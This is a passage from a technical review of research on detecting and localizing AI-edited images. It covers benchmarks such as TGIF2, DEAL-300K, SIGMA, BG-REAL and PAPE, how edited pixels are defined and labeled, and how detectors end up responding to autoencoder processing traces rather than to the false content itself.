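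Even CAT-Net, TruFor and MMFusion perform much worse when an edited image is processed further. In the original TGIF tests, Mareen and colleagues compressed SD2's spliced edits as JPEGs at quality 80. CAT-Net's F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.05, TruFor's from 0.83 to 0.32 and MMFusion's from 0.75 to 0.35. In the later tests, they doubled the size of spliced edits with Real-ESRGAN, a generative upscaler, and shrank them back. This reduced CAT-Net's average from 0.87 to 0.06, while ordinary interpolation reduced it only to 0.76. The upscaler regenerates every pixel, so it removes the camera traces much as a full regeneration of the image does.

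Synthetic-image detectors classify a whole picture as real or generated. Mareen and colleagues tested 17 of them on regenerated edits. Here are the AUROCs of seven, for edits to objects:

| Detector | SD2 | SDXL | FLUX.1 (range of three variants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85–0.88 |
| PatchCraft | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92–0.95 |
| SPAI | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.83–0.86 |
| RINE (trained on diffusion images) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.67–0.78 |
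| LGrad | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84–0.86 |
| UnivFD | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.58–0.69 |
| CNNDetect | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49–0.62 |

Eleven of the 17 detectors exceeded 0.8 on SD2 or SDXL, but only four did so on every FLUX.1 subset. JPEG compression also hurt some of them badly. PatchCraft's AUROC on SD2 fell from 0.98 to 0.66 at quality 80, though DIMD's stayed at 1.00. None of the synthetic-image detectors could detect spliced edits.

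The two kinds of tool therefore only partly complement each other. A synthetic-image detector may flag the regenerated photograph of the delegate, but it can't mark the placard, and its score may not depend on the placard. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes an experiment that restored the original pixels outside the edited region and left the generated content in place. The performance of 14 detectors and two commercial services dropped towards chance, so they had mostly been detecting the regenerated background.

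### Training localizers on regenerated edits

Localizers can learn to find edits in regenerated images. Mareen and colleagues fine-tuned TruFor and MMFusion on images regenerated by SD2, SDXL and FLUX.1, where the edited areas were either objects or random rectangles. TruFor's average F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.72 on objects and from 0.08 to 0.78 on random rectangles, and MMFusion's scores were almost the same. Regeneration must therefore leave some evidence of where the edit is. For example, an editor that adds a placard to a photograph of a doorway reconstructs the doorway from the photograph but invents the placard, which could give the two areas different fine detail.

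On edits to objects, the fine-tuned TruFor's score varied by editor, from 0.87 for FLUX.1 schnell to 0.68 for SDXL and 0.49 for SD2. The order was reversed for spliced edits, where the original TruFor did better on SD2 than on any FLUX.1 variant. The researchers checked whether image quality explained the difference, but found only weak correlations with F1 (at most 0.35) and left the question open.

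Localizers trained only on object edits learned a shortcut. TruFor, trained this way, scored 0.50 on SD2's object edits but 0.23 on random rectangles that SD2 had regenerated. In one example, SD2 regenerated a rectangle in the background and visibly altered a sign, but a version of TruFor trained on SD2's object edits marked a tennis racket. The training images included no edited rackets, so TruFor had apparently learned to mark prominent objects in general. Adding random rectangles to the training data raised its score on rectangles to 0.39 and barely changed its score on objects.

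Training on a single editor did not transfer well to others. After training on FLUX.1's object edits, TruFor scored an F1 of 0.90 on FLUX.1 schnell but 0.10 on SD2. All these F1 scores cover edited images only, so they don't measure how often the fine-tuned localizers would mark pixels as manipulated in a photograph that was regenerated but not edited.

### Subtracting the original photograph

TGIF2 has masks for its edits because the editing models took them as input. When a model doesn't take a mask, the obvious way to make one is to subtract the original photograph from the edited one and mark every pixel whose difference exceeds a threshold.

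Suppose the delegate's photograph has a million pixels and the placard covers 10,000. The editor also raises every red value by 3 on a scale of 0 to 255, a tint too slight to notice. A pixel in the doorway changes from (120, 110, 100) to (123, 110, 100), an average difference of 1 across the three colour channels. With a threshold of 0, the difference map marks all million pixels, and its IoU with the placard is 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.01.

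A threshold of 10 removes the doorway from the map. Pixels where the white placard replaces the dark umbrella differ by around 200, so they remain. But the placard also covers some pale wall, where a pixel might change from (232, 234, 230) to (240, 240, 235), an average difference of about 6. If 3,000 of the placard's 10,000 pixels change this little, the map marks only the other 7,000, and the IoU is 0.7. With SDXL's typical error of 32 levels, the map could still mark most of the doorway at a threshold of 10.

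Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, tested five thresholds on datasets that already had masks. The table gives the F1 scores for AutoSplice, for DEAL-300K, whose editor received no mask, and for five datasets on average:

| Threshold | AutoSplice | DEAL-300K | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
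| 30 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 40 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Subtraction with a well-chosen threshold is good enough for AutoSplice, but no threshold in the test works for DEAL-300K.

Newer editors have the same problem. *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 replaced a red bus with a yellow taxi but also made small changes outside the vehicle, to viewpoint, scale, texture, shadows and reflections. A slight shift in viewpoint is especially troublesome because it creates large pixel differences at every sharp edge in the background.

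### DEAL-300K: teaching a model what to ignore

*DEAL-300K* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats labeling as change detection, which researchers also use to compare satellite images of the same place taken at different times. The aim is to mark changes in content and ignore small differences in pixel values.

The team, at Sichuan University, first fine-tuned the vision-language model Qwen-VL to write edit instructions, two for each of 123,287 photographs from MS COCO. InstructPix2Pix carried them out. For labeling, the researchers trained a change-detection model, SAM-CD, on MagicBrush, an existing set of DALL-E 2 edits with masks. They then improved it by active learning, in which a model labels new examples, a person corrects them, and the model learns from the corrections:

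1. SAM-CD labeled 1,000 pairs of original and edited photographs, an annotator corrected the masks, and the researchers retrained the model. After four such rounds and the removal of poor edits, they had 3,599 edited images for the test set.
2. For the validation set, they accepted masks in which SAM-CD had high confidence, checked doubtful ones by hand and discarded the rest.
3. SAM-CD labeled the 215,165 edited training images without individual checks, though the researchers inspected a random 10%.

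The manual work took one person about 42 hours. The researchers discarded images in which the predicted edit covered less than 1% or more than 99% of the picture, because the editor had probably changed nothing or replaced everything.

SAM-CD's masks had an F1 of 0.92 and an IoU of 0.89 on CoCoGlide, a set of 512 edits made by giving GLIDE a mask. Zhuang and colleagues got the same F1 there by simply subtracting the images and applying a threshold of 10. SAM-CD's scores therefore can't establish how well it labels edits made without masks, which is the reason for using it. The annotator's corrections make the test set's labels more trustworthy than the training set's.

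Existing localizers did very poorly on the edited test images, with an IoU of 0.01 for PSCC-Net and 0.07 for EITLNet. After training on DEAL-300K, they reached 0.25 and 0.43, and Zhang and colleagues' own localizer, MFPT, reached 0.70. MFPT also classified 99.8% of the pixels in authentic photographs correctly. Another localizer, EVP, classified only 54% correctly even after training, so it would mark nearly half of an untouched picture as edited. Some of MFPT's advantage may come from imitating SAM-CD, which produced the training masks and the first drafts of the test masks.

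### SIGMA: adding the instruction

An edit instruction indicates where the edit should be, but the editor may not have followed it. Comparing the original and edited pictures can show what changed, though noise may look like an edit. SIGMA, the annotation system of Zhuang and colleagues, combines the instruction with the comparison.

For the comparison, DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images, converts small patches of both pictures into vectors that describe their content. A slightly tinted doorway should keep nearly the same vectors, while an umbrella and a placard should have very different ones. SIGMA compares vectors from three depths of the network because the early layers represent texture and the later ones represent whole objects.

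For the instruction, a small language model extracts the old object, the new object and the operation. "Replace the umbrella with a placard" becomes "umbrella", "placard" and "replace". Segmentation software finds the umbrella in the original and the placard in the edited picture. SIGMA then combines the two regions according to the operation:

- For an addition, it uses the region of the new object.
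- For a removal, it uses the region of the old object.
- For a replacement or a change of attribute, it uses the overlap of the two regions.
- For a change to the whole image, it gives every patch the same very low weight, leaving the decision to the comparison.

The resulting map is only a guide. In one example, the instruction was to put a coffee table between two armchairs, and the software also marked the armchairs. SIGMA's later layers exchange information between the map and the comparison, which can remove the armchairs from the map because their content hasn't changed.

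SIGMA first learns from inpainted images with exact masks. It then trains on authentic photographs that have been passed through an autoencoder with a little added noise, for which the correct output is an empty mask. Because these photographs are processed like the edited images but not edited, they teach SIGMA to ignore changes that come from processing alone.

SIGMA's masks had an average F1 of 0.90 across the five datasets, compared with 0.78 for the best alternative, the change-detection model DDPM-CD. On DEAL-300K, SIGMA scored 0.76 and DDPM-CD scored 0.21. Adding the instruction raised SIGMA's score on DEAL-300K from 0.67 to 0.75, but raised its average over all five datasets by only 0.01. The instruction therefore helps mainly where the pictures alone are hard to compare.

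Zhuang and colleagues used SIGMA to label about 1.1 million pairs from four public collections of edits, which had instructions but no masks. They fine-tuned six localizers on these pairs and tested them on the five datasets. Average F1 rose for all six, by 0.05 to 0.31. Mask-free edits were still hard to locate, with a best average F1 of 0.45 and no localizer scoring above 0.30 on DEAL-300K.

### LocateEdit-Bench: outlining the named object

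For LocateEdit-Bench, Wu and colleagues located each edit from its instruction rather than by comparing the pictures. ChatGPT extracted the name of the edited object from the instruction, with enough description to identify it, and the segmentation model SAM3 outlined that object. The researchers kept outlines with a confidence above 0.5. This method gives clean masks and suits the dataset's three types of edit: adding an object, swapping one for another and changing an attribute. The dataset does not include removals, which would leave no object in the edited picture to outline.

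An outline of the edited object doesn't record changes elsewhere in the photograph. For example, an editing model that replaces a delegate's umbrella with a placard may also alter the delegate's face, which would still count as authentic. If SAM3 outlines the placard, any wall that the umbrella used to hide and the placard doesn't cover also counts as authentic, although the model had to generate it.

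Localizers trained on LocateEdit-Bench scored well. SegFormer, a general segmentation network not designed for forgeries, did best, with an average IoU of 0.77. PSCC-Net, a specialised localizer, reached 0.62. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding these edits requires understanding the scene as well as detecting low-level traces. But a segmentation network may also do well because every mask is the outline of an object, and some objects are more likely to be edited than others. TruFor's mistake with the tennis racket makes this plausible, but LocateEdit-Bench has no random rectangular masks to test it.

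### What should the label mean?

These methods rest on different definitions of an edited pixel. Suppose the placard covers 10,000 of the million pixels, the newly visible wall 5,000 and a changed shadow on the steps 3,000, and the editor has regenerated the whole image. Three localizers would then have these IoUs:

| The localizer marks | Label: the named object | Label: all changed content | Label: every changed pixel |
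|---|---|---|---|
| The placard | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| The placard, wall and shadow | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| The entire picture | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Each localizer is perfect under one definition of a manipulated pixel. The low scores on TGIF2's regenerated edits also depend on the definition, because TGIF2 labels only the masked region as manipulated even though the editor changed pixels throughout the image.

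*From Masks to Pixels and Meaning* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues for labeling the pixels that changed, because a mask counts pixels inside it as edited even when they hardly changed, and counts altered shadows or halos outside it as authentic. Its dataset, PIXAR, has more than 420,000 pairs of original and edited images. The researchers align each pair to correct for shifts in position and scale, then label the pixels that differ by more than 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 13 of the 256 levels in an 8-bit image.

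They trained the same network with each kind of label and tested both versions against the difference maps. The IoU was 0.12 after training on masks and 0.15 after training on difference maps. Some advantage is expected when the training labels match the test labels. Recall, the share of labeled pixels that the network found, rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but AUROC rose only from 0.550 to 0.552. Training on difference maps mainly made the network mark more pixels and barely improved how well it ranked edited pixels above unedited ones.

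The threshold matters as much as the choice of label. When Shang and colleagues raised it from 0.05 to 0.1 for both training and testing, the IoU of their main model fell from 0.18 to 0.12. They also had to discard images whose difference maps made poor labels. Some had changes scattered across the background. In others, the editor had replaced an object, such as a black oven, with one so similar that few pixels differed enough. Deciding which difference maps are usable therefore takes some idea of what the edit was meant to change.

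Zhuang and colleagues instead count a pixel as edited only if the identity, material, colour or role of what it shows has changed. This is the better definition for detecting misinformation, because a fact checker needs to know that the placard is false, not that the doorway passed through an autoencoder. The fact that a model regenerated the picture is still worth recording, but one label for the whole image is enough.

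Some findings hold under either definition. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) used SIGMA's masks to compare plausible and odd edits, and found a similar pattern after rescoring nine localizers against difference maps.

Defining edits by content still leaves hard cases. If an editor changes a protest photo from day to night, the lighting changes everywhere, and a correct mask might cover the whole picture. DEAL-300K's filters would remove such an image if the predicted edit covered more than 99% of it, and PIXAR's filters also exclude edits that change too much of an image. A localizer can therefore do well on both datasets without having to recognise a false time of day.

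## Do detectors find the edit or the processing that came with it?

When editing software replaces an umbrella in a photograph with a placard, it usually changes the rest of the photograph too. It may resize the image, pass it through an autoencoder and save it in another format. If all the edited images in a dataset have gone through these steps and the authentic ones haven't, a detector can score well just by recognising traces of the processing. It may then flag an authentic photograph that a newsroom has resized or a phone has sharpened with AI.

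### Traces of harmless processing

File formats have caused this problem for years. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, note that by 2013 researchers had found that the forged and authentic images in one tampering dataset differed in JPEG quality. AutoSplice's tests had a similar mismatch. GenImage, a large benchmark of wholly generated images, has real photographs in JPEG and generated images in PNG, so Guillaro and colleagues compressed the generated images before testing on them.

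Image size can be just as revealing. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) examined Chameleon, a benchmark of images from the web. All 14,863 of its real images are 500 pixels wide, but only one of its 11,170 generated images is, so a program that checked only the width would misclassify just one image.

Researchers can equalise formats and sizes, but the trace of the autoencoder is harder to avoid, because every latent diffusion editor has one. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* gives a mathematical account of this trace. Treat a photograph as x = s + n, the scene plus random noise from the camera's sensor. The compressed latent z has room for the scene but little for the noise. An autoencoder trained to minimise squared error therefore outputs roughly the average of all photographs that fit z, written E[x|z]. The variation among photographs splits into two parts:

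Var(x) = Var(E[x|z]) + E[Var(x|z)].

The decoder can reproduce only the first part, and the noise is in the second, so the delegate's doorway should come out slightly too smooth at the finest scale.

Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, found the opposite in photographs from MS COCO. Autoencoder copies had more fine detail than the originals, probably because JPEG compression had removed detail from the originals and the decoder put some back. Whether copies gain or lose detail may depend on how heavily compressed the photograph is. Either difference would let a detector recognise the processing. SAFE, a detector that looks for fine detail, flagged 93% of the copies, although they looked identical to the originals.

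Pandey measured how specific this trace is. An image that came out of an autoencoder hardly changes when the same autoencoder processes it again, whereas a camera photograph changes more. The score is

score = −log(1 − cos(f(x), f(R(x)))),

where R(x) is the autoencoder's copy of image x and f converts an image to a vector. At a 5% false-positive rate, this score caught 94–100% of the images from four versions of Stable Diffusion when R was the exact autoencoder that had produced them. With a nearly identical version of the same autoencoder, it caught only 7–42%. The trace is also fragile. Resizing an image once and saving it again as a JPEG, or blurring it mildly, cost detectors trained on the trace 19 to 27 percentage points.

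### Putting the original background back

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* includes an experiment on 30,000 photographs. For each one, it compares the original, an edit fully regenerated by a latent diffusion model, and a copy of that edit with the original background spliced back in, all saved with the same JPEG settings. The median mask covered about 4% of the image.

Two commercial detectors, Hive and Sightengine, classified over 91% of images correctly when the edits were fully regenerated, but about 55% when they were spliced. Hive detected 83% of the regenerated edits and 10% of the spliced ones, although both contained the same generated objects.

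To find the cause, the researchers varied the object and the background separately. These are the results for Corvi2023, a detector of images from diffusion models:

| Version of the photograph | Generated object? | Autoencoded background? | Flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | No | 1% |
| Original passed through the autoencoder | No | Yes | 91% |
| Inpainted, with the original object put back | No | Yes | 88% |
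| Inpainted | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Inpainted, with the original background put back | Yes | No | 11% |
| Inpainted by RePaint, which has no autoencoder | Yes | No | 10% |

Corvi2023 flagged nearly every image with an autoencoded background, whether or not the image contained anything false. Smoothing the seam around the pasted region raised accuracy by only four points, so the seam doesn't explain the low scores on spliced edits.

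A forger needs no special skill to exploit this. Besides Photoshop, two popular open-source tools can restore the original background if the user changes one setting. Corvi2023 was 57–58% accurate on the output of each of the three.

People also seem to notice the autoencoder's effects. In one test, 153 participants recognised 63.8% of the regenerated edits and 56.2% of the spliced ones, and wrongly called 28.4% of real photographs edited. The gap between the two kinds of edit was 15.5 points for photographs of faces but 0.6 for indoor scenes without faces. The participants probably noticed slight damage to faces outside the edited region.

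### Making fakes from the real photographs

One remedy is to make the training fakes from the same photographs that serve as real examples, so that subject matter, size and format give nothing away. Guillaro and colleagues trained their detector, B-Free, in this way:

1. They selected 51,517 photographs from MS COCO.
2. They gave each photograph to Stable Diffusion 2.1's inpainting model with an empty mask. The model regenerated the picture with the same content.
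3. They had the model replace one object with another of the same category and, in a separate version, with one of a different category.
4. They copied each of these three fakes and restored the original background in the copy.

This produced six fakes per photograph, or 309,102 in all. A network based on DINOv2 learned to separate them from the originals. It processed large crops because shrinking a whole image can erase the fine traces.

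The researchers compared several versions of this training by their average balanced accuracy on ten test sets:

| Fakes used in training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Images generated from descriptions of the photographs | 61.9% |
| Autoencoder copies | 80.7% |
| Photographs regenerated with an empty mask | 81.4% |
| The same, plus replacements within a category | 92.2% |
| The same, plus replacements from other categories | 95.2% |
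| The same, plus noise, scaling and similar changes | 96.4% |

Matching the content raised B-Free's accuracy by about 19 points, and adding edited objects raised it by another 11. But the test sets consisted mainly of wholly generated images, so these gains don't show how well B-Free detects edits.

Chen and colleagues' method, Dual Data Alignment (DDA), makes the fakes resemble the originals even more closely:

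1. An autoencoder copies the photograph, with no diffusion step.
2. A discrete cosine transform breaks the photograph and the copy into patterns from coarse to fine. The software replaces the copy's finest patterns with the photograph's, so that the amount of fine detail is no longer a clue.
3. The software blends the two images pixel by pixel, using r · photograph + (1 − r) · copy, where r is a random weight.

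If a pixel in the doorway has the value 100 in the photograph and 108 in the copy, and r is 0.25, the blended value is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 108 = 106. The detector has to find this weakened trace of the autoencoder.

Chen and colleagues trained the same network with plain autoencoder copies and with DDA. DDA's second and third steps raised balanced accuracy from 86.2% to 95.5% on GenImage, from 85.2% to 94.6% on Synthbuster (a set of images from nine generators), and from 62.8% to 74.3% on Chameleon. The researchers estimate that making DDA's 11,800 fakes takes about 35 minutes, compared with 259 hours for B-Free's.

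Neither method prevents a detector from relying on the background. When backgrounds were restored, the DDA detector caught 19.5% of edits, down from 97.9%. It also flagged 94% of authentic photographs that had only been passed through the autoencoder. B-Free's detection rate fell less, from 97.5% to 64.9%, probably because some of its training fakes had restored backgrounds.

B-Free's performance dropped mostly on small edits. For masks covering up to 5% of the image, it caught 95% of regenerated edits and 51% of spliced ones. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged only about 3% of authentic photographs, so its balanced accuracy on the smallest spliced edits was about 74%. That is above chance, although the researchers describe the 51% detection rate as chance level.

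These results follow from how the methods label their training images. When real and fake images match in content, format and fine detail, the main remaining difference is that a generative model has processed the fakes. *DinoLizer* (2025), a paper on locating inpainted regions, describes B-Free's fakes as "AI-processed images treated as 'generated' images". That label suits wholly generated pictures but is misleading for the delegate's photograph, which an app could pass through an autoencoder without changing what it shows. Chen and colleagues found that even smartphone photographs may contain similar traces, probably because the camera software enhances them with AI.

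### BG-REAL's matched controls

A matched control is an authentic image that has gone through the same processing as an edited one, but with its content unchanged. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (Uluirmak and Kurban, 2026) introduces BG-REAL, a benchmark built around such controls. It has 25,624 images based on 2,485 Open Images photographs, each with one dominant person, animal or object. The edits keep this subject and replace the background. A forger could use such edits to make a delegate in a hall appear to be at a riot in another city, or to fabricate an alibi.

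BG-REAL has five families of edit:

| Edit | Matched control |
|---|---|
| Paste the subject onto a real photograph of another scene | Paste the subject onto a resampled copy of its own photograph |
| Do the same, then adjust the colours with a neural network | Run the colour network on the authentic photograph |
| Generate a new background with Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Pass the photograph through that model's autoencoder, then restore the subject |
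| Generate a new background and relight the subject to match | The same autoencoder control |
| Remove or insert one object in the background | The same autoencoder control |

One test set also has backgrounds from SDXL, Kandinsky 2.2 and FLUX.1 Fill, none of which appear in training. Each model has controls made with its own autoencoder. Other test sets contain kinds of scene or animals that do not appear in training.

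In the current release, all versions of a photograph have the same format and JPEG quality. In the first release, the authentic images were lossless, while the controls and most of the edits were JPEGs. A simple classifier given only file properties, such as format and bits per pixel, flagged 29.8% of authentic images and 100% of controls. Some apparent sensitivity to processing was therefore sensitivity to format. The same classifier now flags 88.9% of authentic images and 89.8% of controls, so it is useless as a detector and no longer separates the two groups.

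The controls allow a second AUROC, which compares edits with their own controls instead of with all authentic images. A detector that responds only to the processing should score about 0.5 on this paired AUROC, however high its ordinary AUROC is.

### What the detectors respond to

Uluirmak and Kurban first tested seven existing detectors without further training. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.504 to 0.745, and B-Free scored highest. At thresholds chosen to maximize F1 on separate validation images, the detectors flagged 55–100% of the controls. Stricter thresholds reduced false positives on authentic images and controls to 7–29%, but the detectors then caught only 21–67% of the edits.

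The six localizers among them flagged controls about as often as untouched photographs, so they were poor at recognising these edits. B-Free, however, was reacting to one kind of processing. It flagged 94% of the autoencoder controls, but 35% of untouched photographs and 32% and 44% of the other two kinds of control. When the edit was a removed or inserted object, B-Free's paired AUROC was 0.113, meaning it usually rated the authentic control more likely to be fake than the forgery. The control is a loose match for these local edits, because its trace covers the whole background and the edit's covers a small area. But a detector that responded to the false content would still have ranked the edit higher.

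Training on BG-REAL helped a great deal. The table gives the ordinary AUROC, the false-positive rate on controls, and the paired AUROC for four kinds of edit. BG-RIFT is Uluirmak and Kurban's own detector. BFDNet and SPDNet are older detectors designed to detect replaced backgrounds and pasted people.

| Detector | AUROC | Controls flagged | New background, SD 1.5 | Local edit | New background, SDXL | New background, FLUX.1 |
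|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesorch | 0.946 | 6.0% | 0.973 | 0.777 | 0.869 | 0.840 |
| BG-RIFT | 0.945 | 9.9% | 0.986 | 0.806 | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| MVSS-Net | 0.917 | 12.5% | 0.952 | 0.704 | 0.809 | 0.818 |
| SparseViT | 0.838 | 30.8% | 0.869 | 0.611 | 0.779 | 0.751 |
| BFDNet | 0.797 | 37.7% | 0.851 | 0.649 | 0.734 | 0.741 |
| SPDNet | 0.669 | 94.6% | 0.789 | 0.564 | 0.647 | 0.695 |

The three strongest detectors evidently detected more than the processing, since they ranked images with new backgrounds from Stable Diffusion 1.5 well above authentic images passed through the same autoencoder. Mesorch flagged 87.9% of the edits, 7.2% of the autoencoder controls and 5.5% of untouched photographs. Unfamiliar subjects caused more false positives. On authentic and control images of animals, the false-positive rate was 12.8% for Mesorch and 35.3% for BG-RIFT.

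Local edits remained hard to detect, as did backgrounds from SDXL and FLUX.1. The generator's age doesn't explain this. Kandinsky 2.2 was also absent from training, yet the same three detectors had paired AUROCs of at least 0.975 on its edits. FLUX.1, the newest of the three generators, was about as hard as SDXL.

Some of BG-REAL's composites have mismatched lighting or perspective, and nobody rated how realistic they looked. Skilled forgeries could be harder to detect than these scores suggest.

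### Why finding a new background can mean outlining the subject

Before training on BG-REAL, the six localizers tended to mark the wrong part of the picture. The correlation between predicted and true masks was negative for all of them, and as low as −0.42. They had been trained on spliced images, in which the inserted part is usually an object. If the delegate were shown in front of a new background, such a localizer would tend to mark the delegate, even though that is the only part still authentic.

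After training, the correlations rose to between 0.74 and 0.82, but these figures can overstate how well a detector finds traces of editing. If an edit replaces the whole background, the correct mask is everything except the subject, so a program can get a perfect score by outlining the subject and marking the rest, without examining any traces of editing.

Uluirmak and Kurban calculated how well this strategy would do, using the true outlines of the subjects. It averaged an F1 of 0.82 over all the edited images because it was perfect on every full replacement. On local edits, where the subject's outline doesn't reveal what changed, its F1 was 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the best trained localizer, Mesorch.

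The outlining strategy also marks the background of every authentic photograph. The researchers pooled the pixels of all images, so false marks on authentic images and controls counted as errors. On this test, outlining scored 0.62 and Mesorch scored 0.94. Mesorch had therefore learned when to mark a background, though its neat masks may depend heavily on ordinary object outlines.

### Training against the controls

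Matched controls can also be used for training. Pandey used them to stop a detector from treating softness as a sign of generation. For each photograph and its autoencoder copy, the training data included a second version of the photograph, labelled real and blurred just enough to differ from the original as much as the copy did. Adding the blurred images reduced the share of degraded real photographs from GenImage that one version of the detector flagged from 39.9% to 4.0%, but also lowered the share of fakes it caught by 8.6 percentage points.

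Another option is to train on spliced edits, whose backgrounds contain no autoencoder trace. In the study of restored backgrounds, an EfficientNet classifier trained only on regenerated edits scored 95.2% on such edits and 56.7% on spliced ones. Training on an even mixture of the two gave 88.8% and 68.1%. Further training on regenerated edits alone lowered B-Free's accuracy on spliced edits from 81.1% to 62.8%, while an even mixture raised it to 83.6%.

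Uluirmak and Kurban's method compares an edit directly with its control. Each training batch contains sets of three images: an edit, its matched control and the untouched photograph. If z is the detector's raw score for an image, the ranking loss is

L_rank = max(0, 1 − (z(edit) − z(control))).

The loss is zero only if the edit scores at least one point above its control. If the edit scores 2.0 and the control 1.4, the gap is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. Training can then reduce the loss by raising the edit's score or lowering the control's, but not by raising both equally because they share a trace. A second term,

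L_inv = |p(control) − p(untouched)|,

penalises any difference between the control and the untouched photograph, where p is the raw score converted to a value between 0 and 1. Both terms add to the detector's usual loss.

The researchers trained Mesorch and BG-RIFT with and without these terms, three times each. Two of twelve comparisons showed gains that were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Mesorch's paired AUROC on local edits rose from 0.777 to 0.860, and BG-RIFT's ordinary AUROC on photographs of animals rose from 0.924 to 0.947. The terms did not significantly change either detector's ordinary AUROC on the main test set or its false-positive rate on controls.

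The terms didn't consistently help with unfamiliar generators. Mesorch's paired AUROC rose from 0.840 to 0.869 on FLUX.1 backgrounds but fell from 0.869 to 0.833 on SDXL ones. Uluirmak and Kurban suggest that the terms train a detector to ignore the trace of Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder, which may have helped it recognise SDXL's. Mesorch also became worse at locating local edits, even as it detected them more reliably. Its localisation F1 on them fell from 0.44 to 0.34, but the results varied widely between training runs.

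## Are plausible edits harder to find than odd ones?

BG-REAL's matched controls are processed like edits but contain no false content. PAPE (Plausible–Anomalous Paired Edits), a November 2026 benchmark, instead keeps the processing the same and varies how believable the edit is. In the delegate's photograph, an editor would replace the umbrella once with a placard and once with, say, an umbrella made of running water. A forger who wanted to be believed would choose the placard. If localizers find the water umbrella more easily, a test set full of odd edits will overstate how well they would work on misinformation.

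PAPE has no captions, but both edits replace the same object in the same photograph, so it holds almost everything else constant, which the comparison of DGM4 with SAMM does not.

### Building the pairs

In *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?*, the paper that introduces PAPE, a Qwen vision-language model lists the objects in a photograph and picks one. It then writes two instructions for replacing that object, one plausible and one odd, in both English and Chinese. The odd instruction has to violate one of six kinds of expectation:

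| Expectation | Plausible replacement | Odd replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Material | A ceramic mug | A mug made of liquid |
| Function | A working watering can | A can that pours although its spout is sealed |
| Anatomy | An ordinary cat | A cat with two heads |
| Position | A book lying on a shelf | A book sunk into the solid shelf |
| Interaction | A hand holding a cup by its handle | A hand passing through the handle |
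| Setting | A chair at a dining table | A traffic barrier at a dining table |

Four editors (Qwen-Image-Edit, FireRed-Image-Edit, LongCat-Image-Edit and FLUX.2) received the same instructions, and each made both edits with the same settings. SIGMA, which several of the same researchers built, produced a mask of each edited region. The researchers kept a pair only if its two masks had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5, so neither edited region could be more than twice the size of the other.

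PAPE contains 47,747 triplets, each with an original photograph and two edits of it. The 6,500 original photographs come from the public collections COCO, ImageNet and Places.

### The gap

The researchers tested nine existing localizers, giving them only the edited image. For each localizer they computed the average IoU on plausible edits, J_P, and on odd (anomalous) edits, J_A. The relative gap is

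gap = (J_A − J_P) / J_A.

On COCO photographs, ObjectFormer's average IoU was 0.186 on plausible edits and 0.221 on odd ones. Its gap is (0.221 − 0.186) / 0.221, or about 16%. A negative gap would mean that a localizer did better on plausible edits. These are the results averaged over the four editors:

| Localizer | IoU on COCO, plausible | IoU on COCO, odd | Gap, COCO | Gap, ImageNet | Gap, Places |
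|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectFormer | 0.186 | 0.221 | 16% | 11% | 28% |
| FMAE | 0.178 | 0.199 | 11% | 5% | 18% |
| IML-ViT | 0.142 | 0.170 | 17% | 11% | 27% |
| PSCC-Net | 0.137 | 0.146 | 6% | 3% | 26% |
| ForgeryTalker | 0.132 | 0.168 | 21% | 19% | 24% |
| SparseViT | 0.074 | 0.102 | 28% | 13% | 26% |
| TruFor | 0.070 | 0.094 | 26% | 17% | 33% |
| CAT-Net | 0.054 | 0.051 | −6% | 11% | 33% |
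| SIDA-7B | 0.028 | 0.045 | 38% | 35% | 42% |

Localizers had lower IoU on plausible edits than on odd ones in 26 of 27 comparisons. The exception was CAT-Net on COCO, where it found almost nothing in either condition. The comparisons are not independent, since all the localizers processed the same images, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

The size of the gap is less consistent. IML-ViT's gap on COCO was 28% for edits by Qwen-Image-Edit and −8% for edits by FLUX.2. ObjectFormer's gap, averaged over the three collections, was 34% when the odd object didn't belong in the setting but only 11% when its material was wrong. Percentages can also make small differences look large. SIDA-7B had the biggest gap on COCO, but its IoU differed by only 0.017 between the two conditions. The largest IoU difference across the 27 comparisons was 0.055, for ObjectFormer on Places.

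The gap also appeared outside the main test. TextIn, a commercial service for detecting manipulated images, had an IoU of 0.072 on plausible edits and 0.122 on odd ones in a sample of 500 pairs. On 1,341 pairs of edited cartoons, all nine localizers did worse on the plausible versions.

### Larger changes and larger regions

An odd replacement might be easier to find because it changes the pixels more. To check this, the researchers measured the average colour change inside each mask, which was 0.264 for plausible edits and 0.269 for odd ones on a scale from 0 to 1. They then kept only pairs in which the smaller change was at least 90% of the larger, which left about 28% of the test pairs. Among these, odd edits were still easier to find in 25 of 27 comparisons, and ObjectFormer's gap on COCO was still 16%.

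The size of the edited region matters more. The masks cover 31.9% of the image on average for plausible edits and 34.1% for odd ones. A program that marked every pixel as edited, without recognising anything, would therefore have an average IoU of 0.319 on the plausible edits and 0.341 on the odd ones, a relative gap of over 6%.

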